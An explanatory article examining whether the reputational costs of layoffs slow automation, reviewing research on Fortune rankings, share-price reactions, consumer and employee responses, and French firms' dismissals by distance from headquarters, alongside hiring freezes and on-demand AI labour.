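# Reputational costs of layoffs as a restraint on automation, and whether hiring freezes and on-demand AI remove it

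## What a layoff costs a company, and how a workforce can shrink without one

In a layoff, an employer ends a job for reasons other than the worker's conduct. Companies lay people off to save money in recessions, close plants, move work abroad or replace workers with machines, and they usually have to do it in public. Customers, staff, recruits, neighbours and politicians may then think worse of the company, and this reputational cost might make managers hesitate before they automate. But a company can also replace workers without layoffs if it stops hiring, lets people quit and retire, and gives their work to software. This has become practical for office work since about 2023, because AI systems now do a good deal of that work and companies can buy them as needed. Whether reputation restrains automation therefore depends partly on how much this alternative costs and how fast it works.

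### One company, several ways to shrink

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 employees, most of whom settle claims, answer customers and check documents. In an ordinary year 1,200 of them quit or retire, and the insurer hires 1,200 replacements. Each departure, whatever its cause, is called a separation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs the main American count of job moves, and its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* divides separations into quits, "layoffs and discharges", and a third group of retirements, deaths, disability and transfers. Besides layoffs proper, the "layoffs and discharges" figure includes people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose season has ended.

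Suppose the insurer buys an AI system that can do a fifth of its work. It could lay off 2,000 people, or it could declare a hiring freeze, which stops or sharply limits recruitment, including for jobs people have left. Under a freeze, the workforce shrinks by attrition, as people quit or retire and the company does not replace them. If the AI takes over their work, this is attrition-based substitution. A layoff affects incumbents, the people who already hold the jobs, whereas a freeze affects entrants, the people the insurer would otherwise have hired. Most entrants will never know they missed out on a job.

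The AI system counts as on-demand AI labour if the insurer pays for it by use and can stop at any time without dismissing anyone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme example of a company using AI this way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Junior posts had meanwhile become a smaller share of its technical hiring. Few employers look like Anthropic, but the insurer could do the same on a smaller scale, doubling its use of AI in a month of storms and halving it afterwards without changing its headcount.

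### The bill for a layoff

Economists call the cost of changing the size of a workforce an adjustment cost. In a layoff, the most obvious adjustment costs are severance pay and legal procedure. Law or contract may require notice, consultation or payment, and the choice of whom to dismiss can lead to discrimination claims. Buy-outs, in which employers pay workers to leave voluntarily, give a rough idea of the sums. Cascio (2009), in *Employment Downsizing and its Alternatives*, a guide for personnel managers, reports that Ford offered between $35,000 and $100,000 per worker, and that 35,000 General Motors workers accepted between $35,000 and $140,000 each to retire early. At $50,000 each, 2,000 departures would cost the insurer $100 million.

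A layoff may also prove to be a mistake. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the contract chipmaker, dismissed about 3% of its staff in early 2009 after a record fall in revenue. Cascio reports that in the next quarter revenue was 80% higher, and the company rehired 700 of the people it had dismissed and offered extra compensation to those who did not want to come back. The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the staff they have laid off because of AI, at a far higher cost, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Replacing workers with AI?*.

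Layoffs also lower morale among the employees who stay, and some of them leave. Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg, two management researchers, found that cutting a workforce by 1% led to a 31% increase in voluntary turnover the next year, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company*. The increase is relative, so if 1,000 of the insurer's employees normally quit in a year, a layoff of 100 would be followed by 310 more quits. The Big Game Hunter's *Before You Do Any Firing* (2008), a short note on a careers website, cites a study in the *Academy of Management Journal* with turnover of 13% at companies that had laid off as little as 0.5% of staff, compared with a little over 10% at companies with no layoffs. Some of that gap probably reflects the trouble the companies were already in, because people also leave struggling employers that have laid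 off nobody.

The costs of a damaged reputation and political attention are harder to estimate in money. A company known for layoffs may have to pay more to attract recruits, or may lose customers in the town where it closed an office. Newspapers add to the damage because they report job losses far more than job creation. Politicians can also ask why a company that receives public contracts or tax relief is laying off their constituents.

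Investors may take the opposite view. Cascio notes that some chief executives cut jobs because shareholders and analysts complain about costs, and that a layoff can show that management is listening. The same goes for AI-attributed layoffs, those for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI now does the work. Share prices often rise when a company presents its cuts as part of an AI strategy, according to press reports cited in *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026). A layoff can therefore hurt a company's reputation with its staff while improving it with investors, and managers whose pay depends on the share price may care more about investors.

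A hiring freeze avoids severance, dismissal procedure and most of the publicity. Neely (2026) writes in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that it needs "no announcement, no consultation and no one to push back". A freeze only partly protects morale. Staff do not see colleagues dismissed, but they will have to do the leavers' work if the AI cannot. A freeze also does not remove the cost of recruiting again after a mistake, but it makes the mistake smaller, because the insurer loses about 100 people a month instead of 2,000 at once and can start hiring again as soon as claims pile up.

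Freezes also have drawbacks that layoffs do not. Cascio calls attrition "unplanned and uncontrollable". The insurer may lose its fraud investigators, whom the AI cannot replace, and keep all its form-checkers, whom it can. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Survival of the smartest* (2009), a researcher named Hom points out that low performers are less mobile and so the most likely to stay in a downturn, which he jokingly calls "dysfunctional retention". A freeze also leaves a company with no beginners to train. Neely describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases with AI, although junior analysts learn the trade by writing and defending such queries.

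### How fast attrition works

Let N be the size of the workforce and a the share of it that leaves each year. With no hiring at all, the number left after t years is

N(1 − a)^t

and the time needed to cut the workforce by a share c is

t = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − a).

For the insurer's 10,000 people, at its usual attrition of 12% and at half that rate, this gives:

| Yearly attrition | Staff after 1 year | Staff after 3 years | Years to a 20% cut | Years to a halving |
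|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8,800 | 6,815 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 6% | 9,400 | 8,306 | 3.6 | 11.2 |

At 12% attrition, a workforce can therefore shrink by a fifth well within a normal planning period. Halving it takes longer than many chief executives stay in the job, and at 6% attrition it takes more than a decade.

Real rates are mostly higher than these. In 2025, American employers lost an average of 2.0% of their staff to quits each month and another 0.2% to retirements, transfers and the like, according to figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Without hiring, that compounds to about 23% a year. The same calculation gives roughly 17% for finance and insurance and 12% for government, so 6% is below the average of any sector the Bureau lists. But these averages overstate how fast a freeze would shrink a company, because many of the people who quit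 in a given month have only recently started, and a company that has stopped hiring soon has no recent starters. Quits also fall when hiring slows. The formula therefore gives only the order of magnitude, and it probably overstates the shrinkage in the later years of a long freeze.

A growing company can automate work without shrinking its workforce. Suppose the insurer's business expands by 5% a year and each employee handles as much work as before. After four years it would need 12,155 people. If it replaces everyone who leaves but holds headcount at 10,000 and uses AI for the remaining work, it has 2,155 fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had, slightly more than the layoff of 2,000 would have removed. Nobody has lost a job, and the insurer still hires 1,200 people a year. If it grows but freezes all hiring, the share of the work that people still do after t years is ((1 − a)/(1 +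 g))^t, where g is the growth rate. At 12% attrition and 5% growth, AI would be doing half the work after 3.9 years, instead of 5.4 without growth.

Counts of departures do not include jobs that were never created. Counts of vacancies do not include them either, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a job opening only if the employer is actively recruiting from outside. The Bureau counts contractors and agency workers at the firm that employs them, so a company that ends a contract with an outside supplier records no separation of its own.

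Interviews can reveal some of this. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers spoke to people at 58 American companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job to an eliminated position, as Neely reports. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from posts left empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Many had also cut back on contractors, particularly offshore ones, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), which notes that the researchers chose the companies for range and not as a representative sample. All of them were Anthropic's customers, and a manager may find it easier to tell a supplier about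 forgone hires than about dismissals. Still, the reductions came mainly from forgone hires and unfilled posts, as the arithmetic would suggest.

National figures are consistent with AI having quietly replaced many workers or hardly any. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 American employers hired at a monthly rate of 3.4% and laid off or discharged 1% of staff, the latter close to the lowest rate on record. Openings in finance and insurance rose by 162,000 that month, which is some evidence against a general hiring freeze in the offices most exposed to AI. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* cites a Yale Insights article that describes AI's effect on jobs as a "big freeze", with early-career employment in exposed roles down by as much as 16%. It also cites an analysis in which more than 80% of companies reported no measurable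 productivity gain from AI. If both are right, some of the freeze must have another cause.

### Three claims and what would count against them

Arguments about layoffs and automation tend to run three claims together:

1. Visible layoffs cost a company reputation.
2. That cost reduces or delays the replacement of workers by machines.
3. Quieter routes, such as attrition and on-demand AI labour, escape the cost.

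Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, layoffs might hurt a company's reputation without changing any decision, because managers think the savings are worth the damage.

Testing whether layoffs damage a company's reputation requires comparing companies that made them with companies in similar trouble that did not. Cascio reports that in studies that followed companies for up to nine years, those that downsized never outperformed, as a group, those that did not. This is suggestive, but weak companies are the ones that downsize, and their weakness may explain both the downsizing and the later performance. If customers, recruits and business peers rated the two kinds of company alike when profits and prospects were equal, that would be evidence against the claim that layoffs damage reputation.

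The claim that reputation slows automation needs evidence about how quickly companies automate, as well as how many people they lay off. Companies that sell to the public, or are the largest employer in a small town, have more to lose than obscure ones. If they handed work to machines just as fast as obscure companies did, reputation would not be restraining automation, however few people they laid off. The claim is also hard to reconcile with companies that volunteer AI as the reason for their cuts, since replacing workers with AI is supposed to embarrass them.

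Freezing hiring would not spare a company the reputational damage of layoffs if freezes caused as much anger, whether among staff who notice unfilled jobs or politicians who notice unemployed graduates. Attrition would not help either if companies that wanted to avoid layoffs did not use it to shrink, or found it too slow to be worth the trouble.

Much of the evidence is about the number of layoffs, but a fall in layoffs can mean either that the insurer slowed its cut or that it made the same cut another way. Suppose the AI is ready today, and fear of bad publicity leads the insurer to choose a hiring freeze over an immediate layoff of 2,000. The reputational cost then delays the cut. At 12% attrition, the insurer takes 1.7 years to shrink to 8,000 people, and in the meantime it pays for about 1,700 person-years of work that the layoff would have ended. At 6%, the figure is about 3,500. If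 the insurer instead needs two years to get the AI working across its departments, 12% attrition keeps pace with the technology and the freeze delays nothing. The insurer has the same 8,000 people on the same date, and its concern for its reputation has only shifted the loss from current employees to people it would otherwise have hired.

Concern for reputation can therefore slow automation only where a company could automate jobs faster than people leave or, if it is growing, faster than departures and growth together open positions. Below that speed, the company can lay off fewer people and still automate just as much.

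## Downsizing and company reputations in the Fortune rankings, 1985–1994

*Fortune* magazine's annual ranking of America's most admired companies records what people thought of many companies over many years, so researchers can use it to study whether layoffs damage a company's reputation. Love and Kraatz (2009) used the ranking in *Character, Conformity, or the Bottom Line?* to study downsizing, the deliberate shrinking of a workforce. They followed companies in the Fortune 100, the largest American corporations, through a wave of job cuts from 1985 to 1994.

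*Fortune* bases the ranking on a survey of corporate executives and Wall Street analysts, who had little reason to dislike downsizing. Analysts generally pressed for it, expecting higher profits, and some of the executives had led it at their own companies. Still, a company that downsized fell by more than one place on average in the next year's ranking, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Following Wall Street's lead can taint corporate reputations, study shows*. Love and Kraatz controlled for financial performance, so the fall does not simply reflect the poor profits that often lead to layoffs.

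Love and Kraatz call the effect strong, although a drop of one place may seem small. A place in the ranking also has no obvious monetary value, so a manager could not easily compare it with the wages a layoff would save.

Flanagan and O'Shaughnessy had already found in 2005 that layoffs lowered companies' standing in the same *Fortune* survey. In its review of earlier research, *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs*, by Landsman and Stremersch, reports that the damage was greater for newer firms, with weaker evidence that it was also greater for smaller ones. Newer firms may suffer more because outsiders know less about them, so each piece of news counts for more. The agreement between the two *Fortune* studies is weaker support than it seems, because both rely on the same survey's respondents and any quirk in the survey would affect both.

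### Character, conformity or results

Love and Kraatz set out to test three explanations of how reputations change. Each makes a different prediction about downsizing.

Under the character account, people judge a company much as they judge a person, by whether it seems trustworthy. Downsizing breaks a commitment to employees, so it should lower a company's reputation even among people who gain from it or recommend it. Under the conformity account, companies win approval by doing what influential people expect of a modern company. Downsizing should then have helped reputations, or at least harmed them less as more companies adopted it. Under the results account, observers care whether a decision works, so their opinion of the company should depend on how downsizing affects profits and the share price.

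The overall fall in reputation favours the character account, since neither of the others predicts a penalty from an audience that approved of downsizing. But character alone does not explain how the size of the penalty varied. The penalty shrank as downsizing spread and had largely gone by the mid 1990s, when downsizing had become more or less accepted, which fits the conformity account. It also varied with the stock market's reaction, as the results account predicts. Love and Kraatz conclude that no single theory is enough.

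Respondents also judged profitable companies that cut jobs to raise earnings even further more harshly than companies in financial peril. Kraatz told the University of Illinois News Bureau that he doubted the executives and analysts knew that downsizing was affecting their opinions. He thought they took it as a sign that the company might betray some other group later.

Companies' reputations may have suffered because of troubles that did not show in their accounts, rather than because of the layoffs themselves. Analysts might, for example, mark a company down because they have heard that its new product is failing. Love and Kraatz allowed for the stock market's reaction, which makes this explanation less likely, because investors would probably have sold the shares if the layoff had revealed hidden trouble. The harsher treatment of profitable companies is only limited evidence against it.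 Respondents may have resented cuts that looked unnecessary, but a layoff at an apparently healthy company also gives outsiders more new bad news.

### What shareholders made of layoffs

Share prices offer a longer record. Farber and Hallock (2008), in *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, collected 4,273 announcements of job cuts that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1970 and 1999, all by companies that had been in the Fortune 500 at some point in those years. For each one they first estimated how the company's shares normally moved with the market,

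R = α + βM,

where R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's. They estimated α and β from a period that ended 30 trading days before the announcement. The excess return on a day is then R − (α + βM), the part of the movement that the market does not account for, and they added this up over the three days around the announcement.

The average reaction was −0.59% in the 1970s, −0.24% in the 1980s and −0.06% in the 1990s. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of about $59 million in the 1970s and $6 million in the 1990s. The 1990s figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

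An obvious explanation is that the reasons for layoffs changed. A layoff because of falling sales is bad news for shareholders, whereas one that cuts costs may be good news. Companies did give different reasons over time, but shareholders also reacted differently to the same reasons:

| Stated reason | Share of announcements, 1970s | Average reaction, 1970s | Share of announcements, 1990s | Average reaction, 1990s |
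|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump in demand | 47% | −0.86% | 31% | −0.41% |
| Costs | 14% | −0.87% | 22% | +0.29% |
| Reorganisation | 9% | −0.11% | 24% | +0.20% |
| Plant closing | 8% | −0.04% | 8% | −1.50% |

Farber and Hallock calculated that the change in the mix of reasons accounted for only about 15% of the shift. The rest came from milder reactions within the categories, which they could not explain. They ruled out the possibility that layoffs had stopped being news, because individual reactions varied as much in the 1990s as in the 1970s.

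Shareholders do not seem to have got used to layoffs in the way *Fortune*'s respondents did. Their reactions to plant closings became more negative. Outside manufacturing, the average reaction was close to zero in every decade, so there was no penalty to fade. Once Farber and Hallock allowed for the other features of the announcements, the change in reactions was statistically clear only among makers of motor vehicles. That change happened between the 1970s and the 1980s, well before the penalty in the *Fortune* ranking faded.

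Share-price reactions also vary a good deal around the near-zero average. *Competitors' Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, finds that between 40% and 50% of companies that announce layoffs see their shares rise. A share price is at best an indirect measure of reputation, because investors may welcome a layoff that staff and customers resent, as sometimes happens with cuts attributed to AI.

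### Customers and staff

Customers can punish a company directly by buying from someone else. Landsman and Stremersch studied 205 layoff announcements by 20 car brands in nine countries between 2000 and 2015. They compared a brand's sales in the country of the layoff with its sales in countries where it had announced no layoff in the year before or after. If BMW announced a layoff in the United States, for example, its German sales could help show how its American sales would otherwise have developed. They also adjusted for how fully the factories were running, because a carmaker that closes a plant may simply have fewer cars to sell.

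Sales in the country where the layoffs took place were 8.7% lower on average than they would have been without the announcement. Buyers also became more sensitive to the brand's prices and less responsive to its advertising. Price sensitivity rose more when the company did not blame falling demand. Companies that automate may therefore face the larger increase, since they are usually seeking efficiency and cannot blame a slump.

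The estimate depends on carmakers planning layoffs for a whole region or the whole world, rather than making them where the brand is selling badly. If they tend to close plants in countries where they are already losing buyers, some of the 8.7% would have been lost anyway. Cars are also an unusual product, because many buyers know which brands are domestic and hear about plant closures, whereas few policyholders know where their insurer checks its forms.

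IESE Business School's *Yes, layoffs are bad for your brand* (2020), a summary of the research for managers, recommends including marketing executives in the task forces that plan layoffs. That might limit the damage to sales without saving any jobs. The damage to a brand may also be too brief to deter a manager who expects years of lower wage costs. According to idw's *The Effects of Mass Layoffs on a Brand* (2023), researchers at three European universities found that a brand's strength fell by 18% on average after a layoff announcement and recovered in about seven weeks.

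Employees take longer to forgive layoffs. Martin (2025), in *Layoffs Cast a Long Shadow*, examined 298,314 reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor, written around 304 layoffs at 197 companies between 2021 and 2025. In the six months after a layoff, the average rating fell by 0.13 stars out of five, enough to move the median company from the 56th percentile of employers to the 41st. Current employees' ratings fell by 0.16 stars and had not fully recovered after two years. Former employees were no harsher than before, but they wrote a larger share of the reviews.

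Martin also found that current employees' ratings fell by 0.22 stars at the companies that had been rated highest and hardly at all at those rated lowest. Good employers may well have more goodwill to lose, but some of the difference is probably regression to the mean, because companies selected for unusually high ratings tend to fall back even without layoffs. Every company in the sample had layoffs, so there is no comparison group for estimating how much of the difference this explains.

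### Waiting for bad news

If layoffs carry a penalty, managers should try to avoid it, and the timing of their announcements suggests that some do. A company in the S&P 500, an index of large publicly traded American companies, announces layoffs about once every five years on average. Yet *Strategic Corporate Layoffs* (Agarwal and Kolev, 2016) found that these companies often announce them within days of one another, while private companies of similar size do not. A shared shock such as a fall in demand would presumably hit both kinds of company, but only the public ones have a share price that investors mark down when they lose faith in the management.

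A layoff announcement by one of the 20 largest companies seems to make other Fortune 500 companies more likely to announce their own, and the effect is twice as strong within the same industry, according to *Layoff Announcements Come in Clusters* (2017), a Southern Methodist University article on the research. The followers tend to have new chief executives whose pay depends heavily on the share price. Companies that many analysts cover do not follow, which Kolev attributes to the market already watching them.

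Waiting helps managers because a layoff looks less like their own failure when the economy is bad or a respected rival has just done the same. Kolev told SMU's Cox School of Business that shares fall less if the announcement comes right after bad economic news. Farber and Hallock's figures partly support this. Share prices reacted less to layoffs announced close to the company's own dividend, earnings or earlier layoff news than to those announced on their own. But the average reaction was no milder in years of high unemployment, as it should have been if a bad economy excused layoffs in general. Any protection may therefore last only a few days after the bad news.

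This behaviour is evidence that managers take the penalty seriously, since otherwise they would have no reason to time their announcements around it. It also shows that they can avoid part of the penalty without cancelling the layoff. A week's delay makes no difference to automation, but Agarwal and Kolev also propose a model in which managers put off layoffs throughout good times, to protect the market's opinion of their ability, and make them when the economy turns down. If that is right, a company that could replace workers with machines during a boom might wait years for the next recession and then do it all at once, so reputation would delay the job losses but not prevent them.

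### Did the penalty prevent any layoffs?

Executives and analysts marked companies down for downsizing in the *Fortune* rankings, but downsizing spread during the same years, so the penalty did not stop it. The penalty may have prevented some layoffs, but the rankings cannot show whether it did. Comparing French companies' dismissals near their headquarters with those far away is a better test of whether fear of bad opinion prevents layoffs.

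Managers may also avoid layoffs for reasons that have little to do with reputation. When unemployment benefits rose by 10%, companies laid off an additional 0.78% of their employees, an increase of about 18% in the layoff rate, according to Columbia Business School's *Could a more robust social safety net prove a boon to business?*. The researchers, Keum and Meier, attribute this to the "moral cost" of layoffs, which is lower when the people dismissed have more to live on. Better benefits may also soften public criticism, but managers could be avoiding some layoffs out of conscience rather than concern for the company's reputation.

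None of these studies recorded what happened to the work after the workers had gone. It may have passed to machines, the remaining staff or a supplier, or the company may have stopped doing it. The studies therefore do not measure any effect of reputational damage on the speed of automation. They do support the claim that layoffs damage reputation, at least with some audiences and for some time, and they give some evidence that the damage affects when companies announce layoffs.

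### How layoffs become normal

The fading of the *Fortune* penalty shows one way the restraint can weaken without any company finding an alternative to layoffs. If enough companies lay people off, observers may stop seeing layoffs as a betrayal. The penalty also fades partly because rankings are relative. If every company in an industry downsized and respondents thought equally less of all of them, their ranks would stay the same. A company that cares about its standing against rivals therefore risks less by downsizing after they do than by going first.

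Layoffs can spread through an industry if each one lowers the reputational penalty for the next. Suppose that ten companies could save $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million from a layoff. The first layoff costs a company $9.5 million in lost reputation, and the penalty falls by $1 million with each company that has already gone ahead. The company that would save $10 million lays people off. The penalty drops to $8.5 million, so the company that would save $9 million follows, and eventually all ten have done it. Only one would have done so if the penalty had stayed at $9.5 million, and none would have if it had started at $10.5 million. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest penalty can hold back a whole industry until one company goes first. This is more plausible because companies tend to follow the largest employers.

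However, the penalty does not always shrink as layoffs spread. Goins and Gruca (2008), in *Understanding Competitive and Contagion Effects of Layoff Announcements*, studied the American oil and gas industry from 1989 to 1996 and found that the damage to share prices grew as layoffs became more common, and spread to rivals that had announced none. Shareholders may have taken the layoffs as a sign that the whole industry was in trouble, whether or not they approved of the companies' conduct.

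Some audiences get used to layoffs sooner than others. Before his study with Kraatz appeared, Love predicted that a new wave of downsizing would probably do little harm to corporate images, because people had come to accept it. He may have been right about executives and analysts, but the car buyers of 2000 to 2015 and the Glassdoor reviewers of the 2020s still reacted badly. Love also suggested that newer practices that help one group at another's expense, such as moving work abroad, might hurt a company's image even though ordinary downsizing no longer did. *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring*, a later experimental study in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, supports this suggestion. It finds that consumers react more negatively to layoffs when the company is moving the work abroad than when it gives other reasons. Public acceptance of layoffs thus seems to depend on the reason for them,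 so a company that replaces its staff with machines cannot count on the tolerance people developed for ordinary restructuring.

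## French companies that dismiss fewer people near their headquarters

If fear of blame prevents dismissals, companies should dismiss fewer people where their managers would feel the blame most. In *Not in My Community*, Bassanini, Brunello and Caroli (2017) looked for this pattern in French employment records. They reasoned that chief executives care most about their reputation in the town where they work and usually live, so companies should be more reluctant to dismiss people near headquarters than at distant sites.

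Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. A union spokesman complained at the time that the distance "really makes it easier for them to make those difficult public statements". Two weeks after the move, Boeing announced almost 30,000 layoffs in the Seattle area. But the attacks of 11 September had just reduced demand for airliners, so Boeing might well have done the same from Seattle. A proper test needs many companies, each with some sites close to headquarters and others far away.

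France suits such a test because of its dismissal law. Companies must follow a more expensive procedure when collective dismissals exceed a certain number, counted across the whole company. Headquarters therefore has to coordinate them. In the United States and Britain the threshold applies to each site, so local managers can decide more independently.

### Blame as a cost of dismissal

Bassanini and colleagues start from a chief executive who runs a nearby plant and a distant one, and whose satisfaction U is

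U = π − b₁D₁ − b₂D₂,

where π is profit, D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of people dismissed at the nearby and the distant plant, and b₁ and b₂ are the reputation the chief executive loses for each of them. People around headquarters mind nearby dismissals more, so b₁ is larger than b₂.

Each plant alternates between good times, when it hires, and bad times, when it dismisses. It goes on hiring, or stops dismissing, at the point where the last worker's yearly output equals

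- in good times: w + λ₁(c + b) + (r + λ₁)h
- in bad times: w − λ₂h − (r + λ₂)(c + b)

Here w is the wage, c the legal cost of a dismissal, b the blame for it, h the cost of hiring someone and r the discount rate. λ₁ is the yearly rate at which good times turn bad, and λ₂ the yearly rate at which bad times turn good. Because b always appears next to c, a chief executive who fears blame behaves as if the law had made dismissals more expensive.

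For example, suppose the wage is €40,000, the legal cost of a dismissal is €20,000, the hiring cost is €8,000 and the discount rate is 5%, and good and bad times each last two years on average. Without blame, the plant dismisses anyone whose output falls below €25,000 in bad times. If the chief executive would give up €20,000 of profit to avoid the blame for one dismissal, that threshold falls to €14,000, so more people keep their jobs. But the plant also becomes more selective about hiring, because it may later have to dismiss the people it takes on. The output it requires of a new worker in good times rises from €54,400 to €64,400.

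The model also predicts that distance matters more when a company employs many people around its headquarters, because the company is more visible there and its chief executive has more to fear. It predicts the same when the community is selfish, in the sense that it cares little about dismissals elsewhere.

### Dismissals rise with distance

Bassanini and colleagues combined social security records with quarterly counts of hires and departures for 2003 to 2007. Their sample covers 5,019 companies and 29,508 sites, excluding headquarters. About three-quarters of the sites were in construction and services. The average site had 136 employees, was 248 km from headquarters and dismissed just under 1% of its staff each quarter. In 99% of cases, a site dismissed no more than 20 people in a quarter, so the evidence mostly concerns small numbers of dismissals, presumably including some for misconduct,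 and much less mass layoffs.

The study compared sites of the same company and allowed for differences in industry, size, age, staff and local unemployment. The quarterly dismissal rate was 0.033 percentage points higher for every additional 100 km from headquarters, an increase of about 3% of the average rate. The average site dismissed about five people a year, and a similar site 500 km further from headquarters would have dismissed about six.

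However, companies may accept a distant site only if it has some advantage, such as a large local market, and that advantage may itself affect dismissals. Bassanini and colleagues therefore worked out where each site would have been if the company had cared only about reaching customers. Keeping the company's other sites in place, they found the local labour market, out of France's 341, where the site would add most to the company's access to demand. They estimated demand from how rugged the terrain was, because people tend to avoid settling in rugged country and terrain, unlike population, does not change when jobs disappear. They then used the distance from headquarters to this hypothetical site as an instrument, a variable that predicts the real distance but should have no other connection with dismissals.

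This method gave an increase of 0.064 percentage points per 100 km, compared with 0.062 for the same sites without the correction. Both figures are about twice the national one because the test leaves out sites in coastal and border areas, where the researchers could not measure demand from abroad. The two figures may be close partly because the hypothetical distance was a weak instrument for the real one, and a weak instrument can pull an estimate towards the uncorrected figure. Its F statistic was 4.76, and economists usually want at least 10. Bassanini and colleagues argue that a weak instrument is a minor problem when one instrument predicts one variable.

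Quits, retirements and the ending of fixed-term contracts did not vary with distance from headquarters, so companies do not seem to have offset the dismissals they avoided nearby by pushing people out in other ways.

French companies that dismiss fewer people near their headquarters may dismiss more people elsewhere to make up for it, so a comparison between their sites may overstate how many jobs local blame saves. For example, a company that needs to cut 100 jobs might dismiss 40 people near headquarters and 60 far away, instead of 50 in each place. The comparison would show fewer dismissals near headquarters, even though the company saved no jobs overall. Bassanini and colleagues note that D'Aurizio and Romano found that Italian family firms expanded employment around their headquarters during the Great Recession and reduced it in other regions. The comparison would also miss any blame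 that is equally strong wherever the dismissals happen, such as blame that leads to a national boycott.

### Local blame or poor supervision?

Distant sites might dismiss more people simply because managers supervise them less well. If headquarters knows less about a site, it may spot problems late, and the site may perform badly and have to cut jobs. Three earlier American studies found that companies cut more jobs at distant sites, and mostly explained the pattern this way.

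Bassanini and colleagues used the model's two further predictions to tell the explanations apart. They classed a company as highly visible if its share of all jobs in the area around its headquarters was in the top quarter. At these companies, an additional 100 km from headquarters raised the quarterly dismissal rate by 0.073 percentage points, compared with 0.029 at the others. The gap remained when they controlled for the company's number of employees in the area, which may strengthen unions, and for the share of its workforce there, which could make supervision easier.

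The study measured selfishness using charitable donations in 1887 as a share of the output of each *département* (a French administrative district). Dismissals in 2003 cannot have affected these donations, but the figures are only loosely related to modern generosity, with a correlation of 0.22. The effect of distance was 0.088 percentage points if headquarters were in a less generous *département*, and 0.022 if they were in the most generous quarter of *départements*. A measure based on how many more people voted in presidential than in municipal elections gave similar results.

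The effect was largest for visible companies in less generous places:

| Rise in the quarterly dismissal rate per 100 km, in percentage points | Highly visible company | Less visible company |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in a less generous *département* | 0.159 | 0.043 |
| Headquarters in a more generous *département* | 0.056 | 0.026 |

Poor supervision may account for some of the basic effect of distance, but it does not explain why the generosity of people around headquarters should matter. The evidence on generosity is statistically weak, however, because a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The difference between visible and less visible companies is much clearer, with a 0.3% probability of arising by chance, but it is easier to explain in other ways because visible companies differ from others in many respects. The combined pattern is harder to attribute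 to other causes, and it also held among sites outside the headquarters' region, where local politicians have little reason to offer subsidies in return for jobs.

Chief executives seem to have responded to the people they might meet rather than to their own conscience, which would be similar to the "moral cost" that Keum and Meier inferred from layoffs under more generous unemployment benefits. A conscientious chief executive should also spare a distant town that depends on the company, but a company's visibility around its distant sites made no difference to dismissals. Dismissals also did not rise with distance from another large site that Bassanini and colleagues treated as if it were the headquarters.

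If so, much of the reputational cost may fall on the chief executive personally, and shareholders may be paying for workers the company does not need. The restraint would then be weaker in companies whose owners watch managers closely. The French records cannot be used to check this because they have no information about boards or shareholders.

### Contracts that end without a dismissal

A company can avoid blame without keeping people it no longer needs if it hires them on fixed-term contracts, which end on an agreed date without a dismissal. Bassanini, Caroli and colleagues (2021) studied this possibility in *Escaping social pressure*, using almost 5,000 French companies between 1998 and 2009. They assumed that neighbours blame a company less for letting a fixed-term contract lapse than for dismissing someone, since the contract never implied a long-term job, and that outsiders rarely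 notice what kind of contract a recruit has signed.

In their model, each new job produces output of 1 per period and has a probability γ of becoming unproductive in any period. The chief executive compares the value of

- an open-ended contract: (1 − w)/γ − c − b − h
- a fixed-term contract of D periods: (1 − (1 − γ)^D)/γ − wD − h

where h may differ between the two. An open-ended job lasts 1/γ periods on average and then ends in a dismissal, with its legal cost and its blame. A fixed-term job involves neither, but the company must pay the wage until the contract expires, even if the work dries up.

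Suppose a worker produces €5,000 a month and earns €4,000, in a job with a 3% chance of becoming useless each month. If a dismissal costs €15,000 and hiring costs nothing, an open-ended contract is worth about €18,300 to the company and a one-year contract about €3,000. If blame adds €20,000 to the cost of a dismissal, the open-ended contract loses about €1,700 and the company prefers the one-year contract. With the same blame but a monthly risk of 1%, the open-ended contract is worth €65,000 and the one-year contract about €8,800. Blame therefore changes the company's choice of contract only for jobs it already suspects may not last.

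Distance from headquarters has two opposing effects on the use of fixed-term contracts. Distant sites are harder to supervise, so their jobs are riskier, and the company should offer more fixed-term contracts there. Dismissals near headquarters draw more blame, which should lead the company to offer more fixed-term contracts near headquarters, but only if the community minds nearby dismissals more than distant ones. To identify such communities, the researchers compared turnout in the 2001 municipal elections with turnout in a 2000 national referendum. They called a *département* self-centred if its voters cared relatively more about the local vote, and outward-looking otherwise.

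*Escaping Social Pressure* (Bassanini, Caroli and colleagues, 2019), the working paper that preceded the article, estimated how distance from headquarters affected the share of recruits on fixed-term contracts, which averaged 57.5% across all the sites. For every 100 km from headquarters, the share fell by 2.84 percentage points if headquarters was in a self-centred *département* and rose by 1.76 points if it was in an outward-looking one. Across all companies the two patterns roughly cancelled out, which may be why the earlier study found no relation between distance and the ending of fixed-term contracts.

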